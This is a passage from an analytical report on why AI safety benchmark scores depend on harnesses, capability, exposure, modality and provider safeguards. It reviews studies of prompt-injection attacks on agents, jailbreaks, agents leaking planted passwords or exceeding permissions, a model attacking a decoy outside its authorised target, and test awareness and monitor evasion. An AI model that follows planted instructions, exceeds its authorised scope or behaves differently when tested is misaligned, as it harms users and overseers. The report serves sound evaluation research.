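Other researchers have found similar effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it had to choose from fixed answers and the least biased when it could answer freely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that models are less likely to refuse questions about hazardous knowledge when they have to answer with a letter.

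### Opposite effects on the same questions

Under map-reduce, the average sycophancy score hardly moved, from 33.8% to 34.2%. The individual models moved a great deal. Higher scores mean less sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
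| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

On the same questions, Opus scored 16.8 points lower under map-reduce than with direct access, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Opus dropped from first place to third, and its lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to 2.4. A buyer who picked Opus for its direct score and then ran it under map-reduce would have done better with GPT-5.2.

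The overall ranking changes as well. Of the five models with complete data, Llama 4 has the lowest direct average (67.0%) but the second-highest map-reduce average (67.9%), because the other four lost between 6 and 16 points.

One possible reason for the opposite effects is that the models differ in how often they repeat details about the user when they split the question. The sycophancy questions begin with a description of the user, including political views or values. Opus repeated such details in its smaller questions about half the time and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. The final answer was sycophantic in 75% of cases when the details were repeated, compared with 60% when they were not. Workers that don't see the user's views can't adjust their answers to match them. But DeepSeek repeated the details most often and lost only 4 points, and Gringras did not plan this analysis in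 advance, so the explanation is promising but unconfirmed.

### A single number for safety

Gringras used generalizability theory, the method Hardy and colleagues applied to agent leaderboards, to estimate how reliable a single safety score per model would be if it averaged such results. The estimate is 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance between the models' averages would persist. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anything from useless to very good.

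The interval is wide mainly because the calculation includes only five models. The estimate also depends on how the analysis is done. Leaving out sycophancy raises it to 0.58, and including Gemini's valid results gives 0.37. The earlier version of the study put reliability at 0.000, and Gringras's post said that no combined score could do better than zero. The October version says only that the data can't justify using a combined score to decide whether to release a model. That conclusion is better because failing to show that a score is reliable doesn't show that it is worthless.

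Most of the unreliability comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, which would happen with direct access too. The low estimate therefore also doesn't show that harnesses substantially change the ranking. Averaging over 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses would raise the estimate to only about 0.5.

The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially, even though it explains only 0.5% of the variation in the study's results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Under map-reduce, for example, DeepSeek lost 38 points on TruthfulQA. A harness that helps one model and hurts another adds little to the 0.5% figure, and the 15.1% figure mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder for every model.

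### How far the results reach

The models in this study only answered questions and couldn't send an email, delete a file or deceive a developer, so their scores are at best stand-ins for the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. Gringras argues that if even simple measures of bias and truthfulness depend on the test conditions, tests for scheming may too. That is a good reason to check the scheming tests, but the study has no evidence about them.

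The models date from February 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The harnesses were simple. ReAct, for example, had no web search, so a product that reads outside pages may not match direct access as closely as ReAct did. A configuration error also limited the harness runs to 1,024 output tokens per call instead of the planned 2,048.

Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote much of the testing software and scored highest of the five models with complete data. The main finding doesn't depend on Opus, because the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points without it. But excluding Opus doesn't show whether its own scores were fair. Although every model ran through the same code, small choices about prompts or how to read answers could have suited Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. A replication with software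 built by a different model would be the best check.

### Larger effects in agents that can act

Several other studies from 2026 tested agents with files, accounts and tools. They used different benchmarks and measured what agents do instead of which answer they choose, so they don't repeat Gringras's comparison. Most found larger harness effects, which is plausible because these harnesses also control what an agent may access and how it learns where a piece of text came from.

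In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, message or web page. They ran every task three times in each of three harnesses. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, so lower is safer.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
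| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. GLM-5.2 completed at least 92% of the ordinary tasks in every harness, so it was not safer in Nanobot merely because it did less. The four models' average attack rate ranges from 33% to 55% across harnesses, a much wider spread than the 7.3-point drop map-reduce caused in Gringras's study. A model graded these runs and disagreed with programmed checks about 10% of the time. Errors on that scale could hide small differences but are unlikely to produce a 42-point gap.

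A change of harness can also make one agent safer and another less safe. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored agents from 0 to 1 on whether they stayed within their permissions. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34. When each model ran in its own company's harness, GPT-5.4 fell to 0.34 in Codex and Opus rose to 0.43 in Claude Code, which reversed their order. Both models completed more of their work there than in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 also took many more actions in Codex, and the researchers found that violations increased with the number of actions.

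Securing a harness can make one model much safer and barely help another. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, planted marked passwords in an agent's workspace and checked whether attacks made them leak. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. Against Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, so the safety gap between the two models disappeared in SeClaw. Part of the improvement came from removing features that attackers could use, such as a way to load plugins, so users lost some functions. In SeClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to two of the four types of attack.

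Some effects are smaller. In *ClawSafety* (2026), the attack rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 40.0% to 48.6% across three harnesses.

The attacks in these studies come from hidden text or malicious add-ons. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) instead looked at users who openly ask for something harmful. They sent 50 dangerous chemistry requests to OpenAI models alone and inside five harnesses for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any reply was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself, and on 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses. In the other two, the rate stayed within 2 points, or one request, of its original level.

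The same harnesses had less effect on newer models. DrugAgent, the harness behind the 72%, added 70 percentage points to GPT-5.2's failure rate, 46 to GPT-5.5's and 18 to GPT-5.6 Luna's. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study, failed no more often in any of the five harnesses than it did alone.

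## When inability looks like safety

Bai and colleagues checked that GLM-5.2 still did its ordinary work in the harness where it resisted the most attacks. Many safety tests have no such check. A model that tries to carry out a harmful task but fails causes no harm in the test, and neither does a model that never receives the risky input, so either can rank above a more careful model.

### Exposure, attempt and success

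For a model to cause a particular harm in a test, it has to meet the risk, try the harmful action and succeed at it. The risk might be a user's harmful request or a malicious instruction on a web page. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the overall rate:

completed harm = chance of exposure × chance of an attempt once exposed × chance of success once attempted

Suppose testers send the same 100 harmful requests to two models, so exposure is 100% for both. Model A attempts 60 of the tasks and completes 20% of those, or 12. Model B attempts only 20 but completes 90% of them, or 18. A's overall completion rate is 6 percentage points lower, so it looks safer, even though it attempts three times as many harmful tasks. If A's developer then gives it better tools that raise its success rate to 80%, it will complete 48 tasks.

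| | Model A | Model A with better tools | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Success once attempted | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Completed harm | 12% | 48% | 18% |

For someone who will use both models exactly as tested, the relevant figure is the rate of completed harm, 12% for A and 18% for B. The attempt rate, 60% for A and 20% for B, is a better guide to how well each developer has trained its model to decline harmful work. It is also the largest share of tasks each model could complete with perfect tools, as long as neither became more willing to try. The 48% of tasks that A attempted but failed to complete matter to a company planning to upgrade A's tools, and to a regulator who expects other people to build on A. The success rate among attempted tasks measures only skill.

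### AgentHarm's harmless counterparts

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early benchmark that measures refusal and completion separately. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, and each task requires several simulated tools. Each attempt gets a harm score from 0 to 1 based on a checklist, with partial credit for unfinished work, and another model judges whether the agent refused.

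Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. One pair consists of ordering a fake passport and reporting a lost passport to a consulate. An agent that refuses the harmful task and completes the harmless one is both careful and capable. If an agent fails at both without refusing, the test gives little evidence that it is careful.

| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
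| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

Refusals explain most of the differences between these 2024 models. Claude scored 82% on the harmless tasks it did not refuse, so its low harm score did not come from an inability to use the tools.

Inability mattered more for some other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo often invented inputs for its tools, or called two tools at once when one needed the other's result. Llama 3.1 models often wrote tool requests in the wrong format, and the researchers tried to correct this with a special prompt. The researchers also left out about 16% of the tasks for Gemini models because of an interface error, so Gemini's scores cover a different set of tasks.

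The attempt rate can't be calculated exactly from the refusal rate, because an agent can refuse after taking several steps, and some agents neither refuse nor make a serious attempt. Later benchmarks therefore added more categories.

### Agents that fail to act

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate phones. They collected 700 risky moments from real app sessions and asked each agent for its next action. In one case, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a page selling a subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that scrolls or taps somewhere else does no harm, but it has not shown good judgement.

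Starting every agent at the risky screen exposes them all equally to the risk. In a test of the whole task, a weak agent might get lost before it reached the subscription page. The table shows five of the eight agents on the 684 moments that the researchers could score automatically.

| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
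| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions of all eight agents, slightly lower than Gemini's. It avoided harm at 90.5% of the moments but chose the safe action at only 19.0%. When it took a relevant action, that action was unsafe a third of the time, compared with a seventh of the time for Gemini.

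Some of the "no useful action" cases may not reflect inability, since the category includes anything that matches neither the safe nor the unsafe answer. But Tang and colleagues found that the share of these cases correlates with general skill at using phones and grows when they remove the screen image, as a measure of inability should.

Coding agents show the same pattern. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks that contain a hazard, such as a note in the project files that makes a routine database reset dangerous. Its main harm rate excludes runs in which the agent was incapable of the task. Multiplying that rate by the share of runs that remain gives the harm rate over all runs, shown in the last column.

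| Model | Incapable | Harm in the remaining runs | Harm in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5% | 54.7% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.1% | 72.4% | 53.5% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 24.6% | 75.4% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.8% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.1% | 73.7% | 69.2% |

Ling-flash-2.0 looks 12 points safer than MiniMax-M2.5 over all runs, but it is slightly less safe among the runs in which the agent was capable. Much of its apparent safety comes from failing a quarter of the tasks, although the "incapable" label also covers needless refusals.

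The choice of harness can also make inability look like safety. Hu and colleagues reran all 13 models on 100 of the tasks in three harnesses. Moving from a simple ReAct loop to LangGraph raised the average incapable rate from 11.3% to 22.1%, while the share of safe outcomes stayed at about 26%. The harm rate over all runs therefore fell from about 62% to 52%. On a leaderboard that showed only the harm rate, LangGraph would appear about 10 points safer, although the agents behaved safely no more often.

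*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests ability directly by pairing each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a "capability twin", which keeps the same kind of work but removes the trap. A risky task counts towards the safety score only if the same model in the same harness passes its twin. Programs check for actual consequences, such as whether a fake password reached an outside server. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. Models that passed similar numbers of twins caused very different amounts of harm, so skill alone cannot explain the differences.

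### Whether stronger models do more harm

If a model is willing to do something harmful, making it more capable should increase the harm it completes. For example, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested coding agents that also act in the physical world, reports that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. No model in the study refused anything. The extra reasoning apparently helped Astra finish what it had started, though it may also have made Astra more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The percentages are consistent with as few as 35 or 36 runs per setting, so the difference between low and medium could be a single run.

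The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and its successor V3.2 supports the same conclusion. Harm rose by 15 points across all runs, but by only 7 when runs where the model was incapable of the task are excluded. About half of the apparent decline in safety therefore came from the newer model's ability to do more of the tasks.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case of weakness that looks like safety. It measured how often harmful requests produced harmful output from models that handle both text and images. On the three tasks with text output, Show-o, a small open model, would rank first with an average of 6.9%, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5.

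The study's severity ratings show that Show-o and GPT-5 had low rates of harmful answers for different reasons. A refusal is rated 0, a harmless answer 1, and a harmful answer 2 or 3. On questions about images, Show-o produced no harmful answers and averaged 1.00, so it must have answered almost every request. GPT-5 averaged 0.42, which means it refused more than half of them. Show-o's successor, Show-o2, produced harmful text for 54% of plain text requests, compared with 16% for Show-o. Show-o2 was built on a different language model, which may account for some of the increase.

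Lee, Cho and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between harmful text output and scores on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning about images. The correlation across the four models in their table is 0.90, and four models are too few to establish a general rule. None of the four is a leading commercial model with extensive safety training. GPT-5 does not fit the pattern, because it is far more capable than Show-o but about equally harmless.

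Greater ability can also reduce harm, because many harmful actions are mistakes. In *SABER*, misunderstanding the task caused 48% of harmful runs, and following planted instructions caused 25%. The two most advanced models in that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had the lowest harm rates. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) concludes that the most dangerous agents combine high ability with safety training that fails easily, while weaker planners may "fail safely" on harder tasks. A tester therefore can't correct a safety score for capability by subtracting a fixed amount, because greater capability can increase harms that require skill and reduce harms that result from a lack of it.

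### Instructions an agent never reads

Agents given the same task can differ in how likely they are to encounter a harmful instruction planted in a web page or file. A model without web access can't read an instruction planted on a web page, so it will never follow one. That is an advantage for a company that doesn't need browsing, but it isn't evidence that the model would ignore the instruction if it could read it.

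Two browsing agents can also differ in how often they reach an attack. Suppose testers give both agents 100 shopping tasks and, for each task, plant an instruction on a page that is useful for completing it. Agent C opens that page in 90 tasks and follows the instruction in 10% of those, or 9 tasks. Agent D often gives up early, so it opens the page in only 30 tasks, but it follows the instruction in 20% of those, or 6 tasks. D has the lower attack success rate overall, even though it is twice as likely to follow a planted instruction when it reads one.

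Testers can check this by recording whether the planted text ever reached the model. They can also place the text where no agent can complete the task without reading it, as Feng and colleagues try to do. That placement makes agents easier to compare, but it overstates how often they would meet an attack in ordinary use and gives no credit to an agent that avoids untrustworthy sites. In benchmarks of planted instructions, agents with access to outside material generally remain vulnerable, so a zero from an agent without access should appear as "not exposed" rather than as a perfect score.

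### Text against images

Exposure also depends on modality, since a text-only model can't receive or produce a risky picture. A model that accepts pictures faces additional risks, and several benchmarks have tested whether its safety training carries over to pictures.

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests whose danger becomes clear only when a model combines a picture with a question. For comparison, a Gemini model rewrote each picture and question as one sentence. Of the 13 models compared, 12 scored lower on safety with the picture than with the sentence. The average change was a loss of 7 points, ranging from a loss of 13.8 for Ovis2.5-9B to a gain of 4.7 for MiniCPM-4.5.

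The rewritten sentence may make the danger easier to notice. A photo of a kitchen contains hundreds of details, but a one-sentence description is likely to mention the pan on fire. Some of the 7 points could therefore come from the models' trouble reading pictures, not from weaker safety training.

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out inability as an explanation for differences in refusal rates. They presented 972 harmful requests both as text alone and as text with an image. Adding the image lowered the refusal rate by 26.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models judged that the two versions had the same intent in at least 97% of the harmful pairs. When models answered, between 83% and 98% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request. The models had evidently understood most of the requests they answered, so the drop in refusals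 looks like a real gap in safety.

A gap also appears between types of output. In *UniSAFE*, GPT-5 gave harmful output for an average of 8.1% of requests for text and 30.4% of requests for images. The requests themselves differed, because the researchers wrote separate harmful targets for text and images. The two figures may also measure different things, since most of the text refusals came from GPT-5 itself, while all the image refusals were blocks by OpenAI's system. The row for Gemini 2.5 combines two models, one for text and another for images.

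*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a contrary result. It uses conversations in which the user's intent emerges over several turns. In one, the user asks about people near a cliff edge, and the last question reveals either a harmful plan or concern for their safety. Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely when they could see the image than when they had a written description. For LLaVA-7B, a weaker model, the effect depended on the type of conversation. Stronger models may be able to use details in the picture to recognise a risk.

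Model strength can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.3 points in *CSR-Bench*. The separate comparison of images and text in *MTMCS-Bench* also covers only three models. In one type of conversation, Opus became clearly less helpful to harmless users when it had the image, so part of its gain may be general caution.

Inability can lower a model's safety score as well as raise it. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on everyday questions with a risk that only the image reveals. For example, a user planning a 60-kilometre bicycle ride shows a photo of their gear, which doesn't include a helmet. A model has to point out the danger to earn credit, and a bare refusal counts as wrong. The best of 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave a proper warning in 57.2% of the unsafe cases. A text-only model would almost always fail this test, but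 it would get a perfect score on a test that only counted the harmful pictures a model produced.

### A text-only score beside a multimodal average

A text-only model's safety score therefore can't be ranked against another model's average over text, images and sound. That average includes risks the text-only model was never tested on, which are often the hardest to handle. As with video questions, a model's average can be higher just because it leaves out a modality.

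*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this distortion can be. It presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 versions, using text, images, video and audio alone or in combination. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to inputs they had understood, and its last column averages all 24 versions.

| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Picture or video with sound and text | All versions |
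|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 21.5% |

VITA-1.5 gave harmful answers at a rate of 5.1% on single-modality inputs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.0% over all 24 versions. If VITA could take only one modality at a time, comparing those two figures would make it look about twice as safe as Gemini. Over all 24 versions, however, VITA gave harmful answers about three times as often as Gemini. VITA does have a slight lead on single-modality inputs, and a company that would use nothing else could reasonably count that in VITA's favour.

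### Testing the repairs

Comparing models only on inputs they can all receive removes differences in exposure due to modality. This is the right way to rank a text-only model against others on text, but VITA's results show that such a ranking may reveal little about the inputs it leaves out. The comparison also doesn't correct for skill, because a weak model can still fail at harmful tasks it understands.

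Counting only the tasks a model can do addresses this second problem. Pan and colleagues first ask a model to describe the input and exclude the cases it describes incorrectly, so it earns no credit for a picture it misread. This check would not be enough for an agent, because describing a picture is easier than carrying out a long task. The capability twins are a better check because they require almost the same work as the risky task.

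Scoring each model only on tasks it is able to do also means that the models are scored on different tasks. Suppose A passes 40 of 100 twins and B passes 90. A's safety score then rests on 40 tasks, probably the easiest ones, while B's includes at least 50 that don't count toward A's. If dangers are also harder to spot in the harder tasks, B will look less safe than A even if the two are equally careful. Testers can reduce this problem by also comparing the models on just the tasks whose twins both models passed, though there may be too few of these for a useful comparison if one model is very weak.

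Testers who want to measure ability need the opposite correction, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) therefore leaves refused runs out of its pass rate and counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by its provider.

A simpler fix is to report harm alongside success at useful work. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 models in long conversations with tool use, and describes its results as preliminary.

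| Model | Unsafe completion | Completion of permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is harmless, and not merely because it does little. Opus has a lower harm rate than Llama, but its completion rate for permitted tasks is 25 points lower. The study's combined score is much higher for Llama (95.0) than for Opus (83.1), but a bank might still choose Opus and accept the lost work to avoid a few harmful transfers. Publishing both rates lets readers make that choice themselves.

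A model may complete few useful tasks because it refuses needlessly or because it lacks the ability. In *CSR-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest safety score, 70.3%, but answered only 63.1% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, the lowest rate of all the models. Ovis2.5-9B answered 90.0% of them but scored 36.2% on safety. Together, the two measures suggest that neither model is good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which one measure alone would not show.

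### The case for total harm

A serious objection to all this conditioning is that people are affected by the harm that happens, and they don't benefit from knowing how an agent would have done if it had been more competent. If AutoGLM makes an unsafe choice at 9.5% of risky moments and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, AutoGLM's users face slightly less harm per risky moment, whatever the reason. A safety ranking would mislead the public if it put a model first for its restraint even though that model caused more damage in practice.

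For a finished system in a fixed setting, the objection is right, and total harm should be the main figure. But total harm predicts poorly when the system or setting changes. An upgrade to the model or its tools can remove the failures that were preventing harm, as it did for Model A. People also change how they use a system that fails. Suppose a phone agent's owner reruns it at each risky moment until it does something relevant, and each try is independent. AutoGLM would then make an unsafe choice at 33% of those moments and Gemini at 14%, so the total harm rates for that owner would equal the conditional rates.

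## Protected products ranked against bare models

A provider can make its product less harmful by adding safeguards, without changing the model. Many published comparisons set a product with safeguards against a model that has none.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is called fallback.

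Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a benchmark can have a much higher rate if many of its questions are on those subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before the launch, recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index. It separately reported a rate of 2% on a test of office work.

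Testers had to decide how to score these tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. One of them, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. The API returned a refusal for a flagged request unless the tester had enabled fallback. The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules.

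| Test | Fallback answers count | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The rule hardly affects the overall index, but on GPQA Diamond it moves Fable 5 by 92 places. The 38-point gap also means Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer to more than a third of the science questions, so the 93% doesn't measure Fable 5's knowledge of science alone.

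### One model or two

Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with fallback on and gave it a single entry in the index. It came first with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from another company. Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the index compared one model with two. The reply was that the index ranks services, and a customer who uses Fable 5 with fallback gets answers from both models.

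Fallback probably did not give Fable 5 an advantage over its unprotected counterpart, because it replaced a stronger model with a weaker one. Fable 5's 53% score on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, includes the 9% of questions that went to Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% on the whole exam. If those questions were as hard as the rest, Opus 4.8 contributed about 4 points, Fable 5 answered nearly 54% of the others correctly, and fallback lowered the combined score by less than a point.

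However, fallback helped a lot compared with refusing. If every rerouted task in the index had scored zero, and those tasks were otherwise typical, Fable 5 would have dropped to about 60, level with GPT-5.5. This is a rough estimate, since the index combines ten tests with different scoring, but it suggests that Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 depended on letting the second model answer.

The reply to Delangue is therefore right for customers who have fallback on, but his objection holds for anyone who reads the index as a ranking of trained networks. Readers can make this distinction from Artificial Analysis's announcement, which stated the fallback model and the rerouting rate, but not if they see only "64.9" beside the name Claude Fable 5.

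The product can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic has continued to adjust the safeguards since the launch. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, flagged requests went to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5, and these fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% from June, which was a share of tasks, because a rerouted question with a short answer counts as a whole task but adds very few tokens.

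OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra handles Claude's safeguards in three different ways. According to the footnotes, Opus 5 answered the health questions that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked. For two other tests, the scores listed under Fable come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. Each choice is reasonable, but the scores in Fable's columns come from a mix of Fable and Opus in one row and from a model most customers can't use in another.

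### Opposite effects on capability and safety

Suppose a strong model solves 70% of the tasks on a capability test and carries out 20% of the harmful requests on a safety test. Its provider adds a classifier that reroutes 8% of the capability tasks and 90% of the harmful requests to a weaker model. The weaker model solves half of the tasks and carries out 5% of the harmful requests it receives.

capability score = 0.92 × 70% + 0.08 × 50% = 68.4%

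harmful requests carried out = 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%

The table adds a version that refuses flagged requests outright, and a rival with no safeguards.

| | Tasks solved | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 70% | 20% |
| Strong model with fallback | 68.4% | 6.5% |
| Strong model with refusals | 64.4% | 2% |
| Rival model alone | 69% | 10% |

When both models are bare, the strong one is more capable and the rival is safer. Adding the fallback to the strong model's product reverses both rankings. Either comparison can be useful, but combining the bare model's 70% with the product's 6.5% is misleading because no customer can have both at once.

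Fable 5 is an extreme example. It uses the same network as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as having the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model at its launch, yet classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. An outside partner also found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). These results apply to the whole product, including its classifiers. Anthropic expects the two models to be about equally well aligned because they share a network.

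### OpenAI's scope test

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, while GPT-6 Astra never had. In the sentence reporting these results, OpenAI mentioned missing safeguards only for Sol. If Astra was tested with its safeguards on, a filter could have stopped it from going beyond its target.

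OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) largely rules this out. OpenAI says it ran the whole group of tests without the system-level safeguards meant to prevent such behaviour, and describes this test's conditions as "without cyber safeguards". The statement covers the tests in general rather than each model separately, but nothing in the card suggests an exception for Astra. The result is therefore best read as a comparison of two bare models.

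The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag as a decoy, or honeypot, in the software that runs the test, outside the target the model was allowed to attack. Reaching the decoy took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. OpenAI designed the test after a security incident involving Hugging Face in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central.

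At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI's launch table gives 48.2%, and neither document explains the difference. Astra attacked the decoy in no runs and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3%.

Astra's zero probably doesn't reflect a lack of skill. The test counts attacks on the decoy whether or not they succeed, and Astra solved more of ExploitGym than Sol did, 42.4% against 30.3%, when both ran without production safeguards. It is harder to rule out that Astra behaved well because it recognised a test. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's awareness of being tested and its skill at evading monitors make it hard to be confident in its alignment. OpenAI also warns that the test has only two planted services and can't show that Astra would respect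 every limit elsewhere.

Another set of tests in the system card, run in realistic office software, shows how much a safeguard can change a comparison. OpenAI ran four models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must ask the user before acting. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

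| Model | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |

Terra does better than Sol in both columns. But Sol looks safer than Terra if only Sol is tested with the policy, at 8.0% against 13.5%. The policy also cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about 15 points to 5. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, so the smaller lead is closer to what they would notice when switching from Sol to Astra. The first column is also relevant to developers who write their own instructions.

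In a comparison with Claude, OpenAI used a generic harness and left out the protections it normally adds to its own products. Sol caused misaligned outcomes in 22.0% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. With Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands, Sol's rate fell to 4.3%. OpenAI sensibly gave no Claude figures for that setup, since comparing Sol's 4.3% with Fable's 9.5% would have reversed the ranking. It notes that provider-side safeguards still differed, so even the generic test did not strictly compare bare models.

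In another test in the card, the security company Gray Swan exposed the models to malicious instructions hidden in outside material. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against what OpenAI calls Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". OpenAI does not specify whether Sol had equivalent safeguards, so some of the 18.5-point improvement could come from the safeguards rather than the model.

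### The US government's tests of Chinese models

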